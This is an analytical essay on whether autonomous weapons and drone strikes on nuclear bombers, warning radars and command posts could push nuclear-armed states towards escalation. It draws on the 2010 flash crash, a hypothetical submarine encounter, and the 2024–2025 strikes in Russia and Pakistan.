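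Today's guns and jammers at nuclear sites carry no nuclear weapons, unlike the interceptors at Volk Field, so no single pilot or operator could turn a false alarm into a nuclear explosion. (Analysts believe that Russia still stores nuclear warheads for some of its larger air defence missiles.) The automatic link between bases that failed in 1962 is easier to recreate. Armed forces want drone warnings to travel quickly between bases, because an attack on one airfield may mean that others are next. People can check a warning that arrives as a message, but one that automatically changes the firing mode of guns at another base, or sends bomber crews to their aircraft, repeats the arrangement that connected the fence at Duluth to the runway at Volk Field.

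## Could two automated defences escalate faster than people can stop them?

The false alarm at Duluth spread through one side's own network, and a phone call stopped it in time. A false alarm would be harder to stop if the opponent's machines were reacting too. Each side's system could respond to the other's last move within seconds, and the fighting could escalate before anyone understood how it had begun. Writers on autonomous weapons call this a "flash war".

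### How the loop would work

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe crisis in which two opponents have swarms of armed autonomous vehicles close to each other. One swarm could destroy the other within seconds, so the software on each side has to respond to signs of an attack almost instantly, by evading or by firing before it loses its own weapons. The sign may be false, for example because a camera registers sunlight as a rocket flame or a vehicle swerves due to a fault. If one swarm fires in response to a false sign, the other is then under real attack and responds.

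Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, add that neither side could test or train beforehand for how the two systems would interact. They point to a harmless example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one seller noticed.

The length of such an exchange depends on how many shots each shot provokes. If the average is r, one mistaken shot leads to an average total of 1 + r + r² + … shots, including the first, which equals 1 / (1 − r) if r is below 1. That is two shots if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the exchange can keep growing until a person stops it or the machines run out of targets or ammunition. A vehicle that calls on its neighbours to fire as well raises r quickly.

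Scharre made a related argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Thousands of copies of one program could all make the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. Scharre also thinks that crews limited the damage from the Patriot errors of 2003 by quickly regaining control of their batteries. A fully autonomous battery might have kept hitting friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

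That war also produced something close to a short loop, although a human pilot, not a machine, decided to fire. A day after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to a friendly American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died.

Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines the greater operational speed and reduced human control that autonomous weapons bring, as summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. A flash war, in which automated systems escalate faster than people can stop them, needs both. If a person must approve every shot, the exchange has to wait for that approval, and if the machines are slow, people have time to call them back.

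### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre, Altmann and Sauer all compare a flash war to the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped cause a sudden fall and rebound in US share prices. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the US market regulators SEC and CFTC, records that the main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

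Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' account of how that year's flash crash began. Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

For about nine minutes, the programs of high-frequency trading firms bought what the fund was selling, and then they sold heavily for three, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For another minute and a half, the firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers. They traded about 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 p.m. The fund's program measured only volume, so it could not distinguish this trading from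 a busy market.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter or change orders, and prices then recovered. The pause ended the loop but did not stop the fund's program, which had started it. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market.

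People still dispute what caused the fall. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers found that several causes had probably combined. Scharre thinks automated trading at least made the fall worse.

### Where the comparison fails

Armed forces, like trading firms, hide their programs from their rivals, so nobody can test the programs together. But a battlefield lacks most of what ended the crash. All trades in the contract passed through one exchange, which could stop everyone at the same moment, whereas warring sides have no common authority that both obey. A falling price also attracts buyers who hope to profit, but nobody has a similar incentive to step between two sides firing missiles. After the crash, CME Group asked for common rules on cancelling clearly mistaken trades, but armed forces cannot reverse a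 mistaken attack that sinks a ship.

Physical weapons leave people more time to react than automated trading does, because weapons have to travel while trading orders arrive in milliseconds. A drone flying at 250 kilometres an hour needs 24 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and a cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour needs almost seven. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre called a flash war between physical machines "probably not that plausible" because people could begin to react. Scharre was more worried about computer networks, where attack and response can both take milliseconds.

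How much automation speeds up an exchange therefore depends largely on whether the weapons or the decisions take longer. If missiles take ten minutes to arrive, a machine that decides in one second gains little over a person who decides in one minute. At very short range, or with lasers and jammers, the decision takes up most of the time, so removing the person makes the exchange much faster.

### An encounter near a submarine

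Close contact between the machines of two nuclear powers is most likely at sea. In a talk, Scharre described Sea Hunter, a US Navy ship that can follow enemy submarines without a crew, and asked what it should do if an enemy tried to board it. Shortly before the talk, China had taken an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, then returned it after a protest and blamed someone junior. Scharre imagined a Chinese robot trying to seize an American robot that had instructions to shoot anything that tried to take it.

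Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future* why people would struggle to supervise machines that track missile submarines. Messages travel poorly underwater, so long-distance communication needs a relay on the surface or in the air, which an opponent can jam. Horowitz and his colleagues also expect the forces protecting a submarine to destroy these trackers if necessary.

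Suppose a missile submarine leaves port with three uncrewed escorts, and three uncrewed trackers from a rival state follow it. Each uncrewed vessel carries small torpedoes and is programmed to defend itself and its group. The two groups are about two kilometres apart. A torpedo travelling at 40 knots, or about 21 metres a second, crosses that distance in a little over a minute and a half. A message takes five minutes to reach headquarters through a relay, and an answer takes another five. All these figures are invented.

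| Time | What happens | Could a person act? |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours before | The trackers find the submarine near its port and follow it | Yes, either headquarters could order its vehicles to keep their distance |
| 0 seconds | One tracker turns sharply towards the submarine so as not to lose it | No, unless someone nearby is watching |
| 20 seconds | An escort's software classes the turn as an attack, and the escort fires | Only if the escort has to ask first |
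| 25 seconds | The tracker detects the launch and fires back | Only if the tracker has to ask first |
| 35 seconds | The other four vehicles, alerted by sound signals, fire at each other | Only if they have to ask first |
| About 2 minutes | The torpedoes arrive and several vehicles sink | The submarine's crew could, with very little information |
| 5 minutes | The first reports reach both headquarters | Yes |
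| 30 minutes or more | Aircraft or warships could arrive | Yes, someone has to decide to send them |

The automated part of the exchange ends in about two minutes, three minutes before anyone ashore hears about it. The nearest people are the submarine's crew, who hear torpedoes in the water and may fire their own. Signalling the escorts to stop could give away the submarine's position.

Requiring approval for each shot would prevent the exchange but make the escorts useless against a real attack, because the request and reply take ten minutes and the torpedo reaches its target in less than two. For the reply to arrive in time, the two groups would have to stay about 12 kilometres apart. An agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, of the kind Horowitz has proposed, could set that distance. If there is no such agreement, an owner has a strong reason to let the escorts fire without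 approval.

The nuclear danger comes after the shooting. The submarine's government learns that a rival's armed machines have fought its escorts, but it may be unable to confirm that the submarine survived, because the submarine stays silent to hide. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all carried by submarines, would have particular reason to fear an attempt to disarm it. The rival knows only that its trackers have stopped reporting, and could suspect that the submarine is clearing the area before launching. Both governments would then have hours to talk or escalate.

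Such an encounter would probably happen near a port or in narrow water. Horowitz and colleagues note that finding one submarine in the open ocean and guiding a weapon to it can take hours or days. Near its port, a submarine is also close to its own navy's crewed ships and aircraft, so someone is more likely to notice the trackers during those six hours.

### Four conditions

Two automated defences can escalate without anyone deciding to only if they are in contact, they have authority to fire without approval, their response reaches beyond the place they protect, and nothing can cut the exchange short. The vehicles around the submarine meet the first two conditions, but their exchange ends when the torpedoes run out. Guns around silos fit the conditions less well than the vehicles do.

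Most guns at nuclear sites never come into contact with an opponent's automated weapons. Schelling's two watchmen patrolled the same dark building, but a gun at Kozelsk and a guard's rifle sight in Montana are on different continents. Contact happens when one side sends a machine to the other's site. If that machine is an unarmed reconnaissance drone, it can't fire back, so r in the arithmetic above is zero. Altmann and Sauer do not base their argument on such guns. They class existing automatic defences as stationary weapons that repeat set actions against inanimate targets. *Speed Kills* (Altmann and Sauer, 2016), an earlier version of the argument, adds that autonomous weapons proper would move under their own power and operate for long periods in open surroundings.

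Contact is easier in computer networks, which have no such fences. Horowitz and colleagues worry that an autonomous cyber weapon could accidentally enter an opponent's strategic military networks during a crisis. The opponent might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack on its nuclear command.

Scharre said in 2018 that at least 30 countries had ship or base defences with an automatic mode that can fire without human approval. Examples include the Patriot and the Phalanx gun on American warships. Crews do not normally use this mode in peacetime. They would be most likely to switch it on during a crisis, when an opponent's machines are also most likely to be close by.

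Governments may also give machines this authority because they expect their rivals to do so. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate. This is also a feedback loop, but it develops slowly enough that officials on both sides have years to break it.

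Today's site defences most clearly lack the reach to escalate against each other. A gun with a range of 400 metres can hit almost nothing outside its own site. A jammer reaches further, but a government is less likely to launch missiles over lost signals than over a lost ship. Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems already fire back at the source of incoming fire, which blurs the line between defence and attack. Even so, a Russian airfield that had done this in June 2025 would have been firing at trucks inside Russia. For the loop to cross a border, an alarm at the site would have to trigger missile or air strikes on the opponent's territory. No site defence described in public accounts has such a link.

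The planned American interceptors in orbit would reach much further, because they would hit a missile soon after launch, while it was still over or near the country that fired it. If one mistakenly destroyed a rival's rocket carrying a satellite, the rival might take this for an attack on its missile force. The rival's leaders would still have to decide how to respond, unless they had automated that decision too.

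Each side partly controls the last condition, that nothing cuts the exchange short. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed military "circuit breakers" that would automatically restrict AI-driven operations once fighting passed a set intensity. But a side that pauses may expose itself, because the other side does not have to pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that even in financial markets, an advisory committee thought a five-second pause might be too short if major news broke.

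A limit on the number of shots is easier for one side to adopt alone. If each vehicle in the encounter at sea could fire only once before asking for permission, there would be at most six torpedoes in the water. A gun at a silo could have a similar limit, though its owner would have to accept that a large wave of drones might use up its allowed shots.

Today's guns and jammers at nuclear sites are therefore very unlikely to start a flash war. It is easier to imagine uncrewed vehicles briefly exchanging fire and frightening two governments, especially as navies deploy more armed ones at sea.

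### Speed and human commanders

Faster machines can also affect a nuclear crisis by changing what leaders decide, even if none of the four conditions is met. Horowitz argues that if algorithms speed up conventional war, leaders may fear losing too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They could respond by adopting launch on warning or by giving commanders launch authority in advance. Horowitz and colleagues add that a frightened state might automate more of its launch process or plan to strike first. These deliberate choices, perhaps made years before a crisis, would make a false alarm more dangerous even if every machine worked perfectly.

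Haste also pushes leaders towards mental shortcuts, and Horowitz adds that they may hand part of their judgement to software they trust too much.

Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined a war in May 2024 in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange. In the story, historians are sure that neither side used fully autonomous weapons, but even the people who made the decision are not certain what caused the war. The story is not evidence, but it illustrates how people can be the weak point. RAND concluded from a war game, published in 2020, that the speed of autonomous systems could lead to inadvertent escalation.

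The best evidence that machines speed up human decisions comes from the American campaign against Iran in 2026. According to Vision of Humanity (2026), American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, using a system meant to cut targeting decisions from days to seconds. A single officer approving every target on the first day would have had an average of 86 seconds for each, less time than the vehicles around the submarine took to fight each other.

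Pressure to go faster also comes from the US secretary of war, who has called for the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). The group wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in the use of lethal force, and it considers the spread of AI into more kinds of military work a more urgent problem than full autonomy.

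The Iran campaign shows much less about nuclear decisions. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and American leaders were not afraid of losing their own. No nuclear-armed government has yet lost a conventional war at this pace. The time pressure on commanders is well documented, but the idea that it could lead to a nuclear launch is still an inference.

There are good reasons to doubt that step. Horowitz notes that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so their war plans allow for short deadlines and bad news. Horowitz and colleagues think better processing of sensor data could reassure a government that no surprise attack was under way. They add that cheap commercial technology could help weaker states defend themselves conventionally and so rely less on nuclear weapons.

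Faster targeting does not shorten a ballistic missile's flight, so people still have a few minutes to check a warning. Altmann and Sauer point out that those minutes let people check false alarms during the Cold War. Leaders are more likely to lose the days before a nuclear decision, which they would otherwise use to understand the fighting, consult allies or propose a ceasefire.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that no government is likely to hand a nuclear launch to machines, but that machine speed, along with arms racing and miscalculation, makes people more likely to choose war.

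Fast conventional weapons could bring a leader close to losing a war in days instead of weeks. By Ellsberg's reckoning, that makes striking first much more tempting if the opponent's nuclear forces are exposed, but only slightly more tempting if they are well protected. Defences at bomber bases and command posts therefore relieve some of the pressure to strike first that faster weapons create elsewhere, even if those defences fire only when a person tells them to.

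## What happens when drones strike nuclear bombers, warning radars or command posts?

Ukraine damaged a Russian missile-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed part of Russia's bomber fleet in June 2025. In May 2025 India fired missiles at an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. None of these strikes led to nuclear use, or to any nuclear alert that outsiders could detect, although scholars had long considered such strikes one of the likelier ways for a conventional war to turn nuclear.

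### Why a conventional strike can look like the start of a nuclear one

Nuclear escalation does not require a malfunction or a reckless leader. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, a study of the military competition in Europe in the 1980s, Posen (1992) argued that ordinary land, sea and air warfare could unintentionally build pressure to use nuclear weapons. NATO pilots would have wanted to destroy Soviet air defence radars to reach ground targets, but those radars also helped protect the Soviet Union against nuclear bombers. The US Navy planned to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters, where the Soviet Union also kept its missile submarines. Each commander would have been trying to win a conventional battle, but leaders in Moscow would have seen their ability to retaliate shrink.

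Entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces makes such by-products more likely, and it involves bases and missiles as well as radars and satellites. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, describe several forms of it. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either kind of warhead. American warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia bases its long-range bombers alongside other aircraft. Separating these systems would cost money. China may also prefer to keep its forces mixed, because an opponent will hesitate to hit a missile brigade that might be nuclear.

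James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike made only to win the conventional war that hits a command or warning system shared by nuclear and conventional forces. The strike also weakens the other side's nuclear command. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, expects longer-range conventional weapons to make these attacks more tempting, because warning radars and satellites once used only to detect nuclear missiles will also track conventional ones.

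After such a strike, Russia or China might fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, and might scatter its mobile missiles or put bombers on alert. Washington could then mistake those protective steps for preparations to attack. The United States has less fear of losing its whole force, but it relies heavily on satellites and radars that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. If China blinded a warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get through, American leaders might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, a mistake that Acton and colleagues call "misinterpreted warning". Even if they expected no immediate attack, they might fear losing the sensors they would need to find enemy missiles later in the war. That fear would give them a reason to act before what Acton and colleagues call the "damage-limitation window" closed.

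How much a strike should alarm a government depends on what else could explain it. Suppose a nuclear first strike would include an attack on a particular warning radar 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how much an attack on that radar should raise a leader's estimate of the chance that a nuclear strike is coming, first if conventional wars include such attacks 5 per cent of the time and then if they include them 50 per cent of the time. All the figures are invented.

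| Estimate before the radar attack | Estimate after, if such attacks are rare in conventional war | Estimate after, if they are common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 10% | 67% | 17% |

In a severe crisis between nuclear powers, a single radar attack could raise the estimated probability of a first strike from 10 to 67 per cent, above the 60 per cent threshold Ellsberg's formula gave for an opponent with exposed forces. In a war with a country that has no nuclear weapons, the same attack barely changes the estimate. If attacks on radars become routine, each one becomes less alarming, but a state preparing a real first strike could then hide its opening attack among them.

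### The warning radars, May 2024

On the night of 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked a radar site at Armavir in southern Russia. Four days later Ukraine attacked another at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Both sites detect ballistic missiles coming from the south. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, and showed signs of fire at Orsk but no visible damage to the radar there.

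A Ukrainian official confirmed that the country's military intelligence agency carried out the attacks and said that Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian activity in the south, according to Anchorage Daily News' *U.S. concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024). An American official told the same reporters that the sites had played no part in the war. Acton (2024) partly agreed with both in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*. The Armavir radar could probably detect American-supplied ballistic missiles flying towards Crimea, so it was entangled, but those missiles were already getting through. The Orsk radar was too far away to help Russia in Ukraine.

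Ukraine has not explained how the drones found their targets. SIPRI describes the drones as AI-enabled. But a radar building does not move, so people must have chosen it in advance, and the drone only had to reach a known location.

Russia said little about the attacks. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, was the first official figure to acknowledge them, and suggested that Washington might have directed them. On 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response", but outsiders could not connect any later Russian action to the radars. The United States told Ukraine that it was concerned.

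Acton worried less about the damage than about whether Russia would expect more attacks. Russia's warning system has some redundancy, so losing one radar probably did little harm. But a government that expects to lose more radars has reason to doubt its own warning, and may then launch on a false alarm. Acton thought nuclear use unlikely because it would be out of proportion to the attack. Russia would be more likely to raise the alert level of its nuclear forces to deter further attacks, which carries its own risks.

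In December 2025, Podvig wrote in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one of Russia's warning satellites appeared to be working, though a post soon afterwards said that the satellites "may not be dead yet". Without satellites, Russia would depend on its radars alone and lose several minutes of warning. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's page *Early warning* lists both Armavir radars as operational in 2026, but outsiders can't confirm that they have resumed work.

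### Russia's 2024 doctrine

Russia published a revised nuclear deterrence policy on 19 November 2024. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the policy's five conditions for possible nuclear use, two of which are directly relevant to drones.

One of Russia's conditions for nuclear use covers an opponent's actions against state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Bomber bases, warning radars and command posts all plausibly qualify, even if the attacker uses no nuclear weapons. Acton had pointed out before the revision that Russian doctrine already provided for nuclear use after conventional attacks on nuclear command and control.

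The other condition is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that then cross the Russian border. SIPRI links the explicit mention of drones to Russia's concern about Ukrainian incursions. The remaining conditions concern ballistic missile launches, attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. The policy also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which fits how Russia describes Ukraine and the United States.

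Under a literal reading, Ukraine has met the drone condition many times. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night in March 2025, and the government did not treat this as a nuclear matter. The wording allows this, because "massive" has no number attached and the conditions only make nuclear use possible. Kristensen and colleagues think Putin may find the ambiguity useful, and they find it unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans.

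### Operation Spiderweb, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks parked near bomber bases deep inside Russia. The Security Service of Ukraine reports in *June 1, 2025* that 117 drones attacked four airfields after more than a year and a half of preparation. Kristensen and colleagues count a fifth base among the targets.

Counts of the losses differ widely. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* cites a count by the defence publisher Janes of at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, repeats a senior NATO official's estimate of 10 to 13 destroyed. The satellite images that Kristensen and colleagues studied show the loss of seven Tu-95 long-range bombers and four shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Both types can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia no longer makes either.

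The losses were much smaller as a share of Russia's nuclear forces. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* puts the strategic nuclear bomber force at about 65 aircraft, so seven Tu-95s are about 11 per cent of it. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases. If each bomber accounts for an equal share of those, Russia lost the means to deliver about 22 warheads, just over 1 per cent of the deployed total, but not the warheads, which were not aboard.

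Accounts conflict on how autonomous the drones were. CSIS wrote a few days after the attack that drones "independently located and struck targets" using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. But Vasyl Malyuk, who ran the operation, told Interfax-Ukraine that each operator had a specific plane to attack. A security service statement quoted by Janes reconciles much of this. According to the statement, some drones lost their signal in flight, and software then guided them along a planned route to a target that people had already designated. The Ukrainian accounts are first-hand, but their sources had reason to praise the pilots. On balance, Spiderweb looks like a human-piloted operation with an automatic fallback. By the usual definition, most of these drones were not autonomous weapons, since a person had chosen the target aircraft.

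Russia's first public response was muted. Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to stop further escalation, and the foreign ministry alleged Western help. Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond, and within a week Russia fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Ukraine, calling the attack retaliation. CSIS saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

Russia moved its bombers. Kristensen and colleagues now see most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka, in the far east, and the newer Tu-160s scattered among several bases. The distance makes a drone attack harder, but keeping most of the Tu-95s at one airfield gives an enemy with long-range missiles a better target. Maxim Starchak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warned of growing uncertainty about where Russia's nuclear forces were heading at a time when arms control had stopped working.

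### Nur Khan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought each other in May 2025. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck sites it described as militant camps. Over the next days, both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border. India's included the Israeli-made Harop, which can home in on a radar's signals by itself or attack a target chosen by an operator. Neither government has said how often the drones chose their own targets.

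Early on 10 May India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. The base has transport and refuelling aircraft, so India had ordinary military reasons to hit it. It is also close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages and guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Satellite photographs showed limited damage, mostly to vehicles and a building. People chose the target, and the missiles followed their guidance to it.

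Pakistan struck Indian bases in return. Its officials said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. A ceasefire began later that day. That July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said the armed forces had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile coming at Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead.

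It is hard to say how close the two countries came to using nuclear weapons. Senior officers on both sides said afterwards that neither had moved towards doing so, but they had reason to sound reassuring, just as Sanaullah had reason to stress the danger. In the early 2000s Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, told Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India destroyed a large part of its land or air forces. Strikes on several air bases move towards that threshold, and an Indian commander could not know exactly where Pakistan would set it.

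### High thresholds or favourable circumstances?

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, cited Spiderweb to argue that too many analysts assume conventional attacks on nuclear forces create overwhelming pressure to escalate. The attack on several bomber bases at once seemed to meet Russia's lowered threshold for nuclear use, yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons. An earlier Atlantic Council brief had called "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a state under attack has many better choices than starting a nuclear war. It could hit back conventionally, as both Russia and Pakistan did.

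The alarmed view is that the world was lucky. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* argued that the Armavir attack may have briefly brought the world closer to a catastrophic nuclear accident. Acton argues more carefully that even a small rise in the chance of nuclear war is serious. His argument is harder to rebut by listing attacks that did not lead to escalation, because an uneventful result does not show that the chance was zero.

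Three cases give only limited evidence about the risk of such strikes. If each strike had carried a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of all three passing without it would have been only about one in eight. The record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that such strikes lead to nuclear war almost automatically. But the chance of three such outcomes is 86 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent per strike, and 97 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Three cases are hardly enough to distinguish a 5 per cent risk, which is enormous for nuclear war, from a 1 per cent risk.

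The two sides also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Acton thought a nuclear response to the radar strikes was unlikely, and Massa accepts that a state might use nuclear weapons to stop the destruction of a large part of its arsenal. They disagree about how to treat small probabilities and how far the lesson of Spiderweb applies to attacks by a stronger enemy.

CSIS supplies the best evidence on that last question. Russia said little when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023. In November 2024, after Ukraine hit ordinary military targets in Russia with Western missiles, Russia responded by firing a new nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. This contrast suggests that Russian leaders care more about who is behind an attack than about what it hits.

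If so, Spiderweb is a poor guide to a war in which American weapons hit Russian bombers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not follow the raid with a disarming strike. Russia lost little of its ability to retaliate and had plenty of conventional missiles to respond with. Pakistan did face a nuclear-armed attacker, but the fighting lasted only four days. The evidence supports the conclusion that nuclear-armed leaders can absorb limited losses to their nuclear forces, at least when they do not think a nuclear attack will follow. Malkasian and Constantino (2025), in *Nuclear Powers, Conventional Wars*, went further and saw a dangerous erosion of deterrence in conflicts of this kind.

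Autonomous drones could weaken that last condition. A pilot's signal or a truck driver's arrest helps a government work out who attacked it, and a drone that needs no signal leaves fewer clues. So far this is only an inference, because Ukraine openly claimed Spiderweb.

### Command posts

A strike on a command post threatens every weapon that depends on it. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads that would survive an attack, 100 of them on bombers, and a 95 per cent chance that an order to fire would get through. On average, it could fire 950 warheads. Destroying every bomber lowers that to 855. Damaging the command system so that the order has only a 50 per cent chance of getting through lowers it to 500, even though all 1,000 warheads survive.

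Command posts also serve very few people. Kristensen and colleagues report that only three Russians are believed to hold the briefcases used to authorise nuclear use, and that an order from Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. A government that relies on so few people may see a drone over its command post as an attempt to kill those who could order retaliation, whatever the drone's owner intended.

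One response is to delegate launch authority early, which restores deterrence but weakens central control. If a government delegates to 50 commanders, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake or without good cause during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent. Narang expected Pakistan to give its forces the ability to launch early in a crisis, which is why the strike on Nur Khan matters more than the damage there would suggest. There is no public evidence that Pakistan did so in May 2025.

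The Pentagon's 2019 report on the Chinese armed forces, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, acknowledged that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures" by accidentally weakening nuclear command. Acton notes that if China switched to launch on warning, losing a shared radar would be more alarming, because without it China could no longer count on launching its missiles in time.

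The sceptics' case is weakest on command posts. A state can scatter its bombers to protect them, but that does not help a government that fears it will be unable to order a launch. But the United States and Russia have spare command posts, some of them in the air, so a few small drones could not cut off either leader from their nuclear forces. Smaller nuclear states probably have fewer backups.

### The demand for automatic guards

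These attacks have made governments keener on stopping drones than on punishing whoever sends them. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, points out that Ukraine attacked even though Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. The essay concludes that deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it look futile, may become more valuable.

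American nuclear commanders seem to agree. In August 2026, according to DroneXL, unnamed officials at Strategic Command called Spiderweb "utterly eye-opening" and said the command was looking for ways to protect its communications and command posts from drones. They did not name a specific programme. The same month, the deputy head of Northern Command, when asked, said the command could not defend the country against a drone swarm launched from inside its borders.

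Spiderweb also strengthened the case for letting machines do more to defend airfields. Ukraine sent an average of 29 drones to each of the four airfields it named. An operator who took ten seconds per target would need almost five minutes to approve shots at all 29. Jamming alone would not have stopped every drone, because some kept going after losing their signal.

Some protections against drone strikes don't rely on machines making decisions. Massa wants hardened shelters, backup airfields and, in a crisis, bombers in the air, as well as active defences. Shelters can't shoot down an airliner by mistake, and they are harder to mistake for preparation to attack than bombers that have just taken off. Putting bombers in the air protects them from drones, but to the other side it looks much like the start of a nuclear war.

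Defenders also often don't know what they are facing. A confidential paper described repeated waves of drones over Barksdale in March 2026, but DroneXL reports that Senator Bill Cassidy, after his own briefing, counted only five unauthorised flights, one of them by a hobbyist. An automatic gun would have had to distinguish the hobbyist's drone from the others, over a town, at night or in poor weather.

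### Striking missiles before launch

If cheap drones can destroy bombers on the ground, armed forces will ask whether drones and AI could also destroy missiles before launch. Massa finds the possibility "especially tantalizing" for the United States, which expects China's arsenal to nearly match its own in size by the mid-2030s. Conventional weapons that threatened some Chinese missiles might let Washington build fewer nuclear weapons. The idea also has support outside the United States. *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?* (Desmaele and Cooper, 2026) considers conventional strikes on nuclear forces as part of European deterrence, and South Korea's Kill Chain plan provides for striking North Korean missiles if a launch looks imminent.

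Supporters argue that such strikes would save lives if deterrence failed and would make an opponent doubt that a nuclear threat could work. Whether the capability is worth having depends on how it changes the chance of war. For example, if a nuclear war would cause 100 units of harm and the chance of one in a crisis is 2 per cent without the capability, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. If strikes before launch would cut the harm of a war to 80 units, the capability reduces expected harm only if the chance of war stays below 2.5 per cent (0.025 × 80 = 2), an increase of less than a quarter. Supporters would reply that the capability deters opponents and so lowers the chance of war.

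SIPRI expects the most important retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive such strikes for now, but considers the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea more vulnerable. It also says that China is probably expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about American conventional weapons. These weapons, which the United States wants so that it can avoid building more warheads, may therefore encourage China to build more.

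The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes how autonomy could make matters worse. A state that watched a rival use drone swarms to find and destroy mobile launchers, even in a regional war, might put more warheads on missiles ready to launch on warning. During a crisis, a government might mistake unarmed reconnaissance drones near its launchers for armed ones. A faulty drone might hit a launcher. Planning software trained on poor data could recommend a conventional target without flagging that it also serves nuclear command, a problem Posen described with human commanders.

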